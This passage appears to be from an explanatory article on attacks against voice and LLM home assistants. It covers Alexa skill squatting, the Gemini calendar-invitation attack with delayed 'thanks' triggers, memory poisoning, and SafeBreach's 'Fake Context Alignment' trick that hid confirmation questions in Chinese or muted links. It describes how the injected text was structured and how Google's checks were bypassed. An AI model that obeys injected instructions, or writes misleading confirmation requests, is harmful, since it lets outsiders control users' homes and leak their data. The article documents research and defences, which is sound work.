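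A skill can also impersonate another skill that the user asks for. Neither assistant let users switch directly between skills, so the request went to the skill already running, which could reply as if it were the other one. Of the 9,582 requests that the researchers' published skills received, 52 tried to open a different skill and 485 tried to close the current one. An attacker could have used any of these 537 requests for this kind of deception, although the researchers did not.

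#### What the attacker gets in a smart home

Some users told the sleep-sounds skills to switch off the television. The command went to the researchers' server, which had no connection to their televisions. A squatting skill receives the user's words but not the household's stored credentials for its devices, so it can't open a window that the owner linked through the manufacturer's skill.

However, the skill could tell the user that an open window is closed, or claim that the lock needs setting up again and ask for the PIN. Alexa also let skills send a card to the user's phone app, and an attacker could use the card to show a link to a fake login page.

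Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues suggest in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021) that an attacker could use a fake skill called "lincoln weigh" to unlock the car of someone who wanted "lincoln way". The fake skill would presumably first have to trick the owner into giving it access to the car account.

### What Amazon's review let through

Amazon reviews skills before it publishes them, but Zhang and colleagues got all five of their Amazon test skills approved, along with one on Google's store. Lentzsch and colleagues examined the review process more closely by collecting data on 90,194 skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries and submitting several skills of their own.

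The researchers opened developer accounts under the names of well-known companies and published skills as Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings. Amazon objected only when they tried to use Philips's name. The researchers attributed this inconsistency to manual review by different employees.

Developers could also change a skill's behaviour after approval without a new review, because the code ran on a server they controlled. The researchers published a trip planner, then changed it to ask for the user's phone number. They had already included a way to receive the number in the version Amazon reviewed, but nothing in the reviewed conversation led to it.

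Amazon had a permission system for personal details such as phone numbers and addresses, but a skill could bypass it by asking users for them aloud. The researchers found 166 skills that did so and considered them probably harmless, though an attacker could do the same.

The study does not show what share of harmful skills Amazon catches. The researchers submitted only a few, and asking for a phone number is mild compared with asking for a bank password. Their tests do show that approval is weak evidence of what a skill will do a month later.

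Lentzsch and colleagues' findings on squatting were more reassuring. They tested 36 pairs of similar names already in the store, and for 28 of them Alexa opened the same skill on both test accounts. It usually preferred the correct spelling, which would hinder an attacker relying on a misspelling. But when they published two skills with the same name, Alexa opened the newer one on all three new accounts, even though that skill asked for more personal information. They found no systematic malicious squatting in the store, but they note that Amazon may already have taken steps against it.

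#### How Amazon and Google responded

Zhang, Mi and colleagues told Amazon and Google about the problems in February 2018, according to *Dangerous Skills* (2019), the published version of their study. Both companies acknowledged the problems, and Amazon began to detect empty recordings in skills. Esposito's team was later still able to keep a skill open silently by putting long pauses in its reply.

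Accounts of Amazon's response to the 2021 study differ. Ruhr-Universität Bochum, where some of the researchers worked, said that Amazon had confirmed some of the problems and was working on countermeasures. Threatpost reported that Amazon dismissed the claim of a security threat. Google closed its platform for third-party conversational voice apps in June 2023, which ended the original form of the problem on Google's assistant.

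### Choosing a tool by its description

An LLM-based assistant can choose an app the user hasn't named by comparing the request with the tool descriptions in its context. This should make some older attacks harder, because the model can use the rest of the sentence to work out whether the user meant "luck" or "lock".

A developer can write a misleading description of a tool. Suppose one developer accurately describes a tool as a controller for a particular brand of window, while an attacker describes another as the best choice for every window in the house. The model may have to choose between them using only these descriptions. This attacker writes directly for the model that makes the choice and doesn't have to guess how people will pronounce or phrase a request, as a squatter does.

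A tool's description can also contain instructions, such as an order to include the user's address whenever the model calls another tool. This would be indirect prompt injection, and it could work even if the model never chose the attacker's tool, because the description is already in the model's context.

For Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, this risk is an inference from how LLMs choose tools. The squatting experiments all used the older assistants, so their success rates don't apply to these two. The risk depends largely on who can add a tool and who writes the description that the model reads. If Amazon or Google writes it, an outside developer has little room to mislead the model. If the developer's own server supplies the description and can change it after approval, the assistant has the same weakness as the trip planner.

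## The calendar invitation that operated Google Home

The attack in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) required only the target's email address, whereas an attacker who writes a misleading tool description still has to get the tool into a store. The researchers sent the target a Google Calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the target later asked Gemini about upcoming events and thanked it for the answer, Gemini operated devices in the target's home.

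The home was a flat in Tel Aviv, and the researchers played both attacker and victim, using only their own accounts. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the lights going out, the boiler coming on and the smart shutters on four windows rolling up. The "windows" that the paper reports opening were apparently these shutters. The researchers believe this was the first hack of a generative AI system to have physical consequences.

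The researchers wrote the injected text in plain English and tried it on the version of Gemini that Google's customers were using. Unlike the team that built AudioHijack, they had no access to the model's parameters and did no optimisation. One of their aims was to disprove a common belief that attacks on AI products require graphics processors, inside knowledge and a machine-learning specialist.

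### How Gemini divided the work

At the time of the study, Gemini consisted of a central model, called the orchestrator, and a set of specialised agents. The orchestrator, an LLM such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro, planned how to answer a request and called the agents it needed. Each agent had its own tools. The calendar agent could list, create, change and delete events, and the home agent could operate lights, thermostats, locks and other appliances.

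Google had set two rules to limit the damage if one agent read something malicious. Only the orchestrator could launch an agent. Each agent's context was private, and the orchestrator received only the agent's output. A calendar agent that read an instruction to open a window in an event title had no tool for windows and could not launch the agent that had one.

The weak point was the calendar agent's output. The agent has to return event titles to be useful, and the attacker had written one of them. The attacker's text therefore reached the orchestrator, which, unlike the calendar agent, had permission to launch the home agent.

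### From the invitation to the window

The attack on the flat went through six steps:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with the injected text as its title. If the user's settings allow it, Google Calendar adds the event automatically.
2. The user asks Gemini what is coming up this week.
3. The orchestrator launches the calendar agent, which fetches the events and returns their titles.
4. The attacker's title enters the orchestrator's context. It contains an instruction to wait for the user to say "thanks" and then use the home agent.
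5. Gemini answers the question about the calendar, and the user thanks it.
6. The orchestrator launches the home agent, which sends the command to the windows, the boiler or the lights.

The injected text was far longer than a normal event title. It opened with fake markers suggesting that the list of events had ended and a block of instructions had begun. It then claimed that the user had asked Gemini to act as a home-control agent. It told Gemini to wait, described the action in ordinary words and as a tool call, and listed the replies that should trigger it. A final marker suggested that the user's own words came next.

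Wang and colleagues tested this trick with brackets. Nassi and colleagues do not report whether their markers matched the ones Gemini used internally. An exact match may not have been necessary, because a marker that only looks plausible can still change what a language model produces next.

The attack complied with the rule that only the orchestrator may launch an agent. The orchestrator launched the home agent itself, but on the attacker's instructions, which made it a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. The rule restricted which component could launch an agent, but not whose instructions that component could act on.

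Voice matching and tests for live speech would not have helped, because the request for events and the "thanks" both came from the real user.

### Why the instruction waited for "thanks"

Google also restricted what Gemini could do immediately after reading outside data, so the researchers added a delayed trigger, an instruction to open the window only after the user later used an ordinary phrase.

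Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had found this restriction in November 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard. *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how he got Gemini to call several tools, such as flight and hotel search, while it was analysing untrusted material. But it would not call the tool that opened the user's emails and documents. Google had apparently blocked that tool whenever untrusted data had entered the context.

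However, the block lasted only one turn (one request and its answer). Rehberger wrote an email that told Gemini to search the user's files for a document about cats when the user made another request. He asked Gemini to read the email, and no search happened. He then made another request, and Gemini found the document and printed it.

The limit is probably practical. If one email blocked every sensitive tool for the rest of a conversation, a user who asked for a summary of the morning's mail could not then ask Gemini to open a file. But the email's text stays in the context after the block ends. In the next turn, the newest input is the user's message, so the tool call that follows looks like a response to it.

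Rehberger thought the impact was limited in early 2024 because Google had already closed a route by which Gemini could have leaked the retrieved data to an attacker. He warned that it would be high if another such route turned up, or if Google added tools that could write or change things. The home agent was such a tool. In the Tel Aviv flat, the title entered the conversation when the user asked about events, and the home agent acted in a later turn, when the user said thanks.

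An attacker can make a trigger as narrow or as broad as they like. For the home devices, the researchers chose "thanks" and a few other replies that people give without thinking. For deleting a calendar event, they let almost any English word the user said next serve as the trigger. According to Wired, one version of the Zoom attack was triggered when the user answered "no" to an offer of further help.

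The trigger works only within the conversation that contains it. If the user closes Gemini without replying, the window stays shut. But the event remains in the calendar, so the next question about the week's appointments would presumably put the instruction back in Gemini's context.

The delay may also make the cause harder to find. The user sees the shutters rise after saying thanks, but the request that caused this was an earlier question about meetings.

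### Fourteen scenarios in five classes

Nassi and colleagues list 14 scenarios and sort them by how far the attack spreads from the agent that fetched the attacker's text. The table gives their risk rating for each scenario.

| Class | What the injected text does | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes Gemini's replies during one conversation | Abusive messages (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
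| Long-term memory poisoning | Changes what Gemini stores about the user between conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | Uses another tool of the agent that fetched the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Gets the orchestrator to launch a different agent | Opening the windows (critical), starting the boiler (high), switching the lights (high) |
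| Automatic app invocation | Gets Gemini to open another app on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video through Zoom (critical), leaking meetings (very high), leaking emails (critical), a worm (critical) |

Short-term context poisoning is the first step in all the other attacks. By itself, it only changes what Gemini tells the user. In one video, Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis followed by abuse. In another, the user thanked Gemini, and it recommended investing in a Kickstarter project and gave a link.

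All three home scenarios used the Gemini mobile app and began with a calendar invitation. The calendar agent fetched the invitation's text and the home agent carried out the instructions in it, so the attacker gained a power that the calendar agent lacked. The researchers call this privilege escalation. The user could easily reverse all three actions, but only after noticing them. Someone who is away may not discover for hours or days that the boiler is on, and the researchers count the wasted energy as a small financial loss.

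The attack could also reach beyond Gemini's own agents by opening other apps, but only on Android, because it relies on that system's permission to start apps. When Gemini opened a web page, the request revealed the phone's internet address and therefore its approximate location. When it opened a Zoom link, the phone joined the attacker's meeting and sent live video. The researchers used two invitations to steal the titles of the user's meetings. The first made Gemini build a web address containing the titles, and the second made it open that address when the user said thanks. The attacker's server recorded six titles.

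#### What the researchers demonstrated

In the paper's summary, the researchers say they demonstrated 14 scenarios, but in the text they infer three of these from other results. For phishing, they point out that the link to Kickstarter could have led to a fake login page instead. For disinformation, they rely on an earlier experiment by Rehberger. For the worm, they reason that a message that can steal a user's contacts could also be sent on to those contacts, but they do not describe building such a worm.

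Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger hid an instruction in a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini to summarize it. The summary ended with an offer to tell him more. When he accepted, Gemini saved several false facts about him, including that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. When he later asked his age, Gemini still answered 102. A false memory like this lasts beyond the conversation, unlike the instruction to open a window.

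The home scenarios do not depend on any such argument, since the researchers recorded videos of them. But the paper's appendix repeats the text for the window where it should give the text for the lights, so readers can't check from the paper exactly which instruction switched the lights.

### Promptware

Nassi and colleagues call attacks of this kind promptware, which they define as "prompts engineered to behave like malware". Cohen and Nassi had already used the word in the title of a 2024 study. On the project's website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair distinguish promptware from two terms that people often use for the same thing. Indirect prompt injection is the route by which the text reaches the model, and jailbreaking is the use of text to get past the model's safety restrictions. Promptware is the complete malicious text, which may use both.

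The researchers call this kind of invitation a targeted promptware attack. The attacker picks the victim and the outcome in advance, whereas Mirai scanned the internet and infected whatever it found. The attacker can reword the text endlessly without changing its effect, so a filter that looks for known wording will miss new versions. To attack more people, he only has to send more invitations. The attack does require the user to do something, but many people do it several times a day. The researchers could not decide whether to count that as one click or none, so they settled on "1/2-click".

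The comparison with malware is more useful for describing the harm than the repair. A security program can find and delete malware, but the invitation installed nothing on the phone, boiler or shutters.

### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues rated the scenarios by adapting ISO/SAE 21434, a standard that car makers use to assess cyber threats. They scored each scenario's impact and likelihood, then looked up the combination of the two scores in a table.

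Impact has five grades, from negligible to critical, in four areas. The highest grade in any area becomes the overall impact. The home scenarios came out as follows:

| | Safety | Privacy | Money | Daily operation | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Severe | Critical | Negligible | Minor | Critical |
| Starting the boiler | Moderate | Negligible | Minor | Minor | Moderate |
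| Switching the lights | Moderate | Negligible | Minor | Minor | Moderate |

Likelihood is the average of six factors. Each has a score from 0 to 3, and a higher score means an easier attack. The researchers scored every scenario once as they found Gemini and again on the assumption that Google had added five defences, among them user confirmation and checks on what goes into and comes out of each agent. The scores for the window were:

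| Factor | As found | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3: a laptop or phone | 1: a cluster of graphics processors |
| Expertise | 2: a computing graduate | 1: a specialist with a doctorate in AI |
| Window of opportunity | 3: at any time | 3: at any time |
| Knowledge | 2: the user's email address | 0: details of how the assistant works |
| Preparation time | 3: less than a day | 0: several months |
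| User interaction | 2: a frequent request | 2: a frequent request |

The average without the defences is

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 15/6 = 2.5

Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". Together with a critical impact, this makes the risk "critical", the highest of six levels. With the defences, the average is

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 7/6 ≈ 1.17

which falls in the band for "unlikely", from 0.6 up to 1.2. An unlikely attack with a critical impact has a "medium" risk. The boiler and the lights have only a moderate impact, so their risk falls from "high" to "low".

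These scores are the researchers' own judgements, and some are open to dispute. They graded the danger of a burglar climbing through an opened window "severe", but graded the privacy risk "critical" because someone could photograph the user at home through it. Their scale reserves that grade for stolen passwords or emails and for live recording of the user, whereas an open window leads to recording only if someone outside has a camera. If the privacy grade were also "severe", the overall risk would be "very high" instead of "critical".

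The burglary argument is also weaker if the windows in the flat were actually shutters, because raising a shutter exposes the room to view, but the glass behind it may still be closed. In a home with motorised windows or a connected lock, safety would be the more serious concern.

The score with defences is also very close to a boundary. One more point on any factor would raise it to 8/6, or 1.33, which counts as "moderately likely" and makes the risk "high". For instance, the researchers assume that an attacker would need several months to get past the defences. If it took three weeks, that factor would rise from 0 to 1, and the defences would lower the window's risk by two levels instead of three. The lower score is a forecast, because the researchers did not build the five defences and attack them.

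#### Seventy-one or seventy-three per cent

The paper's best-known figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. By its listed ratings, the share is 71%, or 10 of 14 scenarios, with four rated critical, two very high and four high.

The difference may come from counting one scenario twice. DEF CON's *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), the abstract for the researchers' conference talk, mentions 15 exploitations instead of 14. The paper's table has two entries for streaming video through Zoom, one starting with an invitation and the other with an email. If both count, 11 of 15 are high or worse, which is 73%. The researchers do not explain the figure, so this is only a guess.

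The two percentage points are unimportant. A percentage of scenarios is a weak measure anyway, because the researchers chose the scenarios. If they had listed a thermostat and a fan separately, the percentage would have changed without any change to Gemini.

#### What "very likely" leaves out

The videos show that each home attack worked at least once, but neither the body of the paper nor its appendix gives a success rate or the number of attempts. Esposito and colleagues, by contrast, reported how many of their attempts to switch off a light through an Echo succeeded.

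The likelihood score does not fill this gap, because it measures how easy an attack is to try. The chance that an invitation opens a window in a stranger's home would be roughly

P = P(event reaches calendar) × P(user asks Gemini) × P(Gemini adopts the instruction) × P(user gives the trigger)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Even if each were 90%, P would be only about 66%. The user-interaction factor roughly covers the two steps that depend on the user. No factor covers the calendar's settings or how often the model follows the injected text.

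The researchers also knew what was in the flat. The knowledge factor includes only an email address, but an attacker would also have to guess whether there is a connected boiler, unless they already knew the home, as a former partner or recent guest would.

### The report to Google and its reply

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google, with videos, through its bug bounty programme on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes and met the researchers online on 6 March. The 90 days ended in late May, and the researchers presented the work publicly in August.

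In June, Google published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), which names calendar invitations as one way to carry hidden instructions. According to the paper, the protections Google listed either did not work during the experiments or were not yet in place. Tom's Hardware's *Google's AI could be tricked into enabling spam* notes that it is unclear when between February and June Google introduced them.

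Google also wrote a reply, which the researchers printed in full. It thanks them for helping to "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack" and lists what the company had changed:

- Gemini now asks for explicit approval before risky operations, including device control and actions that cross from one application to another.
- It is better at recognising and removing suspicious links.
- A classifier, a model trained to sort text, filters out malicious instructions in outside content.
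- Google repeated the researchers' original prompts, along with many variations, to test the fixes.

The first change matters most for a smart home because a request for approval gives the user a chance to stop the window from opening. Google describes its tests as extensive but gives no results. The paper has the same gap, so outsiders don't know how often the attack worked before the fixes or how often a variation worked afterwards.

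The best outside evidence comes from later tests at SafeBreach, the security firm where Yair works. *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) reports that Gemini refused the original delayed trigger in every attempt. The firm then found a variant by trial and error, which Google said it had blocked by November 2025. Trial and error takes far less effort and computing power than the months of work and cluster of processors that the paper forecast. The comparison is imperfect because Google's fixes differed from the five defences the researchers had scored.

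The words "theoretical" and "novel" in Google's reply deserve some scepticism. Google calls the techniques and the scenarios theoretical, which is fair for the worm, since the researchers only argued for it, but the shutters did move, on a command from Google's own service. Operating a home through a calendar title was novel, but Google had known about the delayed trigger since Rehberger reported it in November 2023, about 15 months before the Tel Aviv report.

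When Rehberger reported the false memories in December 2024, Google assessed the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. He recommended that Gemini ask for confirmation before every sensitive action once untrusted data had entered the conversation. Google described a similar measure in its reply to Nassi and colleagues.

### How practical the attack was

Andy Wen, a security director for Google Workspace, told Wired that Google took the flaws "extremely seriously" but disputed part of the demonstration. He said the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add events to a user's calendar. If he is right, a stranger's invitation would not have reached an ordinary user's calendar without that user's help.

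Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes one option that adds invitations from everyone and another that adds them automatically only if the sender is known. The paper lists a third, which adds an event only after the user responds to the email. Google introduced the known-sender option in July 2022, when Chrome Unboxed reported that Calendar would still show everyone's invitations by default.

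That default has since changed. *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, which the scheduling company Calendly updated in September 2026, says that by default Google Calendar automatically adds events only from people the user has dealt with before. Brown University's *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators* calls this a new default meant to stop malicious invitations. Neither source says when the change happened, so it is unclear whether Wen was right about accounts in early 2025.

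One of the researchers' main arguments depends on the default setting. They expect that most people never change it, because most people are not security experts. This helps the attacker if the default accepts invitations from everyone, but protects the user if it accepts only known senders.

According to Wired, the researchers replied to Wen that they had carried out some of the 14 attacks through an email subject or a document title. A calendar setting does not keep a stranger's email out of the inbox. In the paper, an email subject started a Zoom call and leaked information about the user's mail, but all three home demonstrations used a calendar invitation. An email subject would probably have worked for the shutters too, since it reaches the orchestrator in a similar way, but the paper does not show this.

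#### Attackers whom the victim knows

The stronger argument is that some people who would want to attack a particular household already count as known senders. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) defines known senders as people in the same company domain, people in the user's contacts and people the user has interacted with before. A colleague, a former partner or a landlord would usually qualify.

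Nassi and colleagues give the examples of a boss or spouse who wants to know where the user is, and a former friend who wants to get into the flat. Such a person may also know which devices are there and when the user is at home. The known-sender setting doesn't stop this attacker unless the user removes them from the contacts. Even that may not be enough, because the setting also treats people the user has interacted with before as known senders.

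The stricter setting also has a small social drawback. The paper quotes Google's warning that the setting may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could lead some people to leave it off.

The researchers suggest that a stranger could avoid the calendar altogether by putting instructions in the name of a restaurant on Google Maps, where Gemini would read them when a user asked for somewhere to eat nearby. They did not test this.

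#### Easy and rare

Wen also told Wired that malicious hackers had not exploited these flaws and that real-world prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". The researchers rated nearly all their scenarios "very likely", but they were scoring how little an attacker needs, while Wen was describing how often attacks happen. An easy attack can still be rare if few criminals have a reason to use it, and burglars have little reason to because there are simpler ways into most flats.

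An average user can reasonably decide how much to worry based on how rare these attacks are, but rarity is a poor guide for someone whose former partner is good with computers. The attacks could also become more common quickly, because an attacker can send one working text to any number of addresses. Rehberger told Wired that the attacks might take a hacker some effort, but he thought nobody would want a spammer's email to turn on their heating without their prior approval.

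Gemini remained vulnerable to malicious calendar invitations after Google's fixes. In January 2026, TechBriefly's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* reported that the security firm Miggo had used invitations to make Gemini leak the contents of private meetings, though not to control a home. Google's separate model for detecting malicious prompts had let the instructions through because they looked harmless.

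## Phone notifications and the user's "yes"

The variant that SafeBreach found after Google's first round of fixes begins with an ordinary chat message from the attacker. The phone's owner asks Gemini to read out the notifications, which include that message. Gemini then asks about opening a window, in a language the owner doesn't understand, and follows with a harmless question in English. The owner answers "yes" to the English question, and Google Home opens the window.

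By then, Google required Gemini to get the user's approval before it operated a device. The owner said yes without knowing that the answer concerned a window.

### From a chat message into Gemini's context

Or Yair, one of the three researchers behind the calendar attack, started with a Gemini feature called Utilities, which can read and answer notifications on an Android phone. The feature isn't available on iPhones or the web (The Hacker News, 2026), so this route exists only on Android. When Gemini read the notifications, the text of incoming messages entered its context just as event titles had. According to SafeBreach, the injected text from the calendar attack needed only minor adjustments.

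Google Calendar can keep out invitations from strangers, but most messaging apps show a notification for any incoming message. SafeBreach lists WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, SMS, Instagram and Messenger as possible routes and calls the attack surface "effectively infinite".

The attacker could change what Gemini told the owner without operating a device. In one demonstration, Gemini announced a WhatsApp message that the owner's manager had never sent, asking the owner to upload research documents to a Google Drive folder. The attacker didn't need to know a name, because they could instruct Gemini in the injected text to use the first real sender in the notifications.

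Asking for confirmation doesn't help against a faked message, because Gemini calls no tool and so there is no action to confirm. If the message seemed to come from the owner's partner and asked the owner to unlock the door for a plumber, the owner would give a genuine command and confirm it, knowing it would unlock the door. SafeBreach did not test this scenario.

### How Yair got past Google's check

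Gemini refused every time Yair tried the old delayed trigger. He then varied the conversation. The window opened if the user asked for it directly, or if the injected text made Gemini ask whether to open it and the user said yes.

Yair inferred from Gemini's behaviour that Google compares the user's reply with Gemini's last output before it lets a powerful tool run. A "yes" makes sense if Gemini has just asked about the window, but not if it has only read out some notifications. Google could also have produced this behaviour without a separate check, by training the model to call such tools only when the conversation supported it. In both cases, the evidence of the user's approval is text in the conversation, and the attacker can influence Gemini's half of it.

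When Gemini asked openly about the window, the user could still hear the question and say no. Yair therefore needed a question that would satisfy Google's check without alerting the user. He called the method Fake Context Alignment and built three versions of it.

| Version | What Gemini says aloud | Where the question about the window appears |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign language | A question in Chinese, then an English one asking if that was all | In the speech, in Chinese |
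| Muted link | An apology for an error, then a question asking if the user is there | On the screen, as the text of a link |
| Combined | A harmless question in English | On the screen, in Chinese, as the text of a link |

The last two versions depend on a quirk in Gemini's speech output, which skipped links hidden behind clickable text. In the first version, the user hears a burst of Chinese, which Yair expected people to dismiss as a glitch. In the combined version, the user doesn't hear the Chinese, and someone who glances at the screen but can't read Chinese still won't understand the question.

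### What the demonstrations reached

The attack reached Google Home. SafeBreach describes using the foreign-language and muted-link versions to open a window, and SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* confirms that the firm published videos of the Google Home attack. SafeBreach also lists boilers and lights among the devices an attacker could control, but it doesn't describe a demonstration with either. The videos don't show how reliable the new method was, and SafeBreach gives no success rate for it.

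Yair also made the phone join a Zoom meeting and stream live video. Google had made this harder since the calendar attack. Gemini now checked web addresses against Safe Browsing, Google's database of dangerous sites, and refused any that were unknown or rated unsafe. It also seemed to refuse addresses with extra data attached, even on safe sites.

However, a site that has been harmless for a while usually counts as safe, and Gemini followed redirects without asking the user. An attacker could therefore use a site with a clean record to redirect the phone to Zoom. For the demonstration, Yair set the test phone to treat a server on his own network as safebreach.com, so the real website never redirected anyone to Zoom.

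The Safe Browsing check and the user confirmation had a similar weakness. Gemini checked one address but opened another, and Google's software applied the user's answer to a different question.

With the user's unwitting "yes", Gemini also saved a false name, "Danny", in its long-term memory and created a daily task to read the user's recent messages at 8 PM. Both changes could outlast the conversation, and the researchers' calendar attack had achieved neither. SafeBreach warns that a false memory could affect Gemini on the user's other devices, including a smart speaker, because the memory belongs to the Google account. The daily task might be more useful to an attacker because it could let them send Gemini a new message to read each day, although SafeBreach doesn't describe using it that way.

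### Saying yes without knowing to what

Confirmation is supposed to let a person check a decision that the model might get wrong. For that to work, the person has to know what the assistant will do if they say yes, and be able to prevent it by saying no. In Yair's attack, the user could say no but had no reason to, because the only question they understood was whether Gemini had finished or whether they were still there.

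The software had a record of a question about the window, then a yes, then a command to open the window. These entries were consistent with one another, but they did not show whether the user had heard or understood the question, so comparing them more carefully would not have exposed the attack.

Treating a "yes" as an answer to only the latest question would have helped against the foreign-language version, where the harmless question came last. The attacker could probably get around this rule by putting the silent link after the spoken question. The user would still answer the question they heard, but the latest question in the record would be the one about the window.

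The model also wrote the request for the user's approval while under the attacker's influence, even though Google had added that approval as a safeguard against a misled model. This is another example of the confused deputy problem.

Esposito's team had to play a recorded "yes" to an Echo. In Yair's attack, the real owner answers, so a voice check would accept it.

#### Why voice makes this harder

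On a screen, an assistant can show a box that names the action, with a button labelled "Open window". The box stays there while the user reads it, and the assistant can treat a press of the button as approval of that action only. The user can also see where a message ends and the box begins.

A voice assistant usually reads the message aloud, then asks its own question in the same voice. The listener can't look back at an earlier sentence, and a spoken "yes" doesn't indicate which question it answers. If two questions come in a row, the software has to guess which one the user meant.

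Gemini also opens the microphone automatically after asking a question, which encourages a quick reply. SafeBreach argues that this makes multi-step attacks easier by voice than by text. People are also most likely to have notifications read aloud when they can't pick up the phone. A driver, for example, can't safely check the screen for a hidden link.

An on-screen confirmation doesn't protect users if the model can draw the box or write the button's label. People also press buttons without reading them, but a screen at least gives them a chance to read the question first. Yair's muted link took that chance away from someone who was only listening.

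### What a valid confirmation would need

Trusted software outside the model should write the confirmation question. When the model produces a tool call, an ordinary program can hold the call, look up the action and device in the household's list, and fill in a fixed sentence such as "Open the living-room window?" The program should not use the model's own description of the action.

The program should take the language from the user's settings and make sure the whole sentence is spoken aloud. This would defeat both the Chinese question and the muted link. The question must also be separate from the content Gemini is reading, preferably after a distinctive sound or in a different voice. The answer should apply only to the call the program is holding. If the user says nothing or seems to be answering something else, the window should stay shut.

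In an example from Google (2025), a user tells Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the events it has found before asking for confirmation. The user then knows what a yes would delete, but only if injected text can't change the list.

An attacker might still trick the user into saying yes to the trusted question. If he controls what Gemini says just before it, he could have Gemini announce a microphone test and ask the user to say yes to whatever comes next. A distracted user might miss the word "window" in the question, though a careful one would probably notice it. For a ground-floor window or a lock, it would be safer to require a tap on a screen as well, or to refuse the action while Gemini is reading messages.

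Fixed sentences suit home devices because there are only a few actions and the owner already knows the devices by name. They work less well for memory, because after asking "Remember this about you?" the program must read out a fact that the model supplied, which could be misleading or in another language. Daily tasks are also a problem, because one yes lets Gemini act again on later days, when the user may have forgotten about it.

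### What Google fixed

Yair reported the attack to Google on 17 August 2025. Google gave the report high priority and confirmed on 14 November that it had blocked both the notification injections and the new way around its check on delayed triggers. SafeBreach published the details on 3 June 2026.

Google made the change on its own servers, so users had no update to install. The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone has used the attack in the real world. Users who still don't want Gemini to read their notifications can disconnect Utilities in Gemini's Connected Apps settings or withdraw the Google app's permission to read them.

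Google attributed the fix to a better content classifier, which would stop the attack before Gemini asked its misleading question. SafeBreach doesn't report any change to how Gemini words a confirmation or links it to an action. If Google didn't change this, a message that got past the classifier could still trick the user into unknowingly authorizing an action.

### Other attacks published after the fixes

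Miggo's calendar attack got past Google's detection model because each instruction looked like something a user might reasonably ask for. Miggo put instructions in the description of an invitation and waited for the user to ask Gemini about their schedule. Gemini then summarised the user's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and told the user the time was free. In many company calendars, the attacker could then read the summary in the new event.

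Miggo doesn't mention any request for approval before Gemini created the event. Google's rule requiring approval for device control and actions across apps may not have covered reading one calendar event and creating another.

Miggo may have tested this attack before Google's November 2025 classifier update. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) dates Miggo's report to 19 January 2026, but the injected text mentions Saturday 19 July, a date that fits 2025. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how well the update works. Google has since blocked this attack too.

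Researchers at RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, attacked the small on-device language model in Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. Apps can use this model through Apple's developer framework. Fox News reports that the researchers succeeded in 76 of 100 tests, using adversarial prompts and Unicode tricks that exploit unusual ways of encoding text. They told Apple about the attack in October 2025, and according to RSAC, Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

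RSAC did not attack Siri by voice or operate a smart home, and the updates came before Apple released Siri AI. RSAC's result doesn't show whether the new assistant would follow instructions in an email, and it isn't evidence about Google's fixes. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* warns that the new Siri is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, but it doesn't report a demonstrated attack.

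No one seems to have published an indirect prompt injection against Alexa+. BGR's *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* (2026) calls Alexa devices "surprisingly secure" and says researchers have disclosed fewer new flaws since 2022. However, its examples are mostly attacks on the older Alexa through opened hardware, malicious skills or deceptive links. They are little help in predicting how Alexa+ would treat an instruction in a forwarded email, or whether its owner would understand a confirmation question before saying yes.

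## Defences, and which attacks each one stops

Google stopped the notification attack with a better classifier, which should catch the injected text before Gemini acts on it. Manufacturers can also keep outside text away from the part of the assistant that chooses actions, or restrict what the assistant is allowed to do to a device regardless of the text it has processed. The choice matters because a classifier that misses one message in a hundred may be adequate for an assistant that controls a lamp but far too weak for one that unlocks the front door.

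### Google's five layers

In June 2025, Google published a list of five defences for Gemini.

Classifiers look for malicious instructions in the emails, files and other material that Gemini fetches. If only one email is suspicious, Gemini leaves it out and answers from the rest, but it gives no answer if all the material contains malicious instructions. Google built the classifiers on a catalogue of attacks it compiled with the help of outside researchers.

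The next layer, which Google calls security thought reinforcement, surrounds the fetched material with reminders to do what the user asked and ignore any hostile instructions. Wang and colleagues found that long markers around such material, with explicit labels such as "BEGIN", blocked more injections than short ones, while emoji markers never brought the attack success rate below 10%. But a reminder is only more text in the context, and a written warning did little to stop AudioHijack's altered recordings.

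Gemini also removes suspicious links from its answers and doesn't display images from outside addresses. Injected text can put private data into an image's address, and fetching the image then sends that data to the attacker's server. Google says blocking these images protects Gemini from EchoLeak, a flaw of this type that needed no click from the victim. These measures protect the data in emails and calendars, but they don't stop an injected command to switch on a boiler, because that command contains no link.

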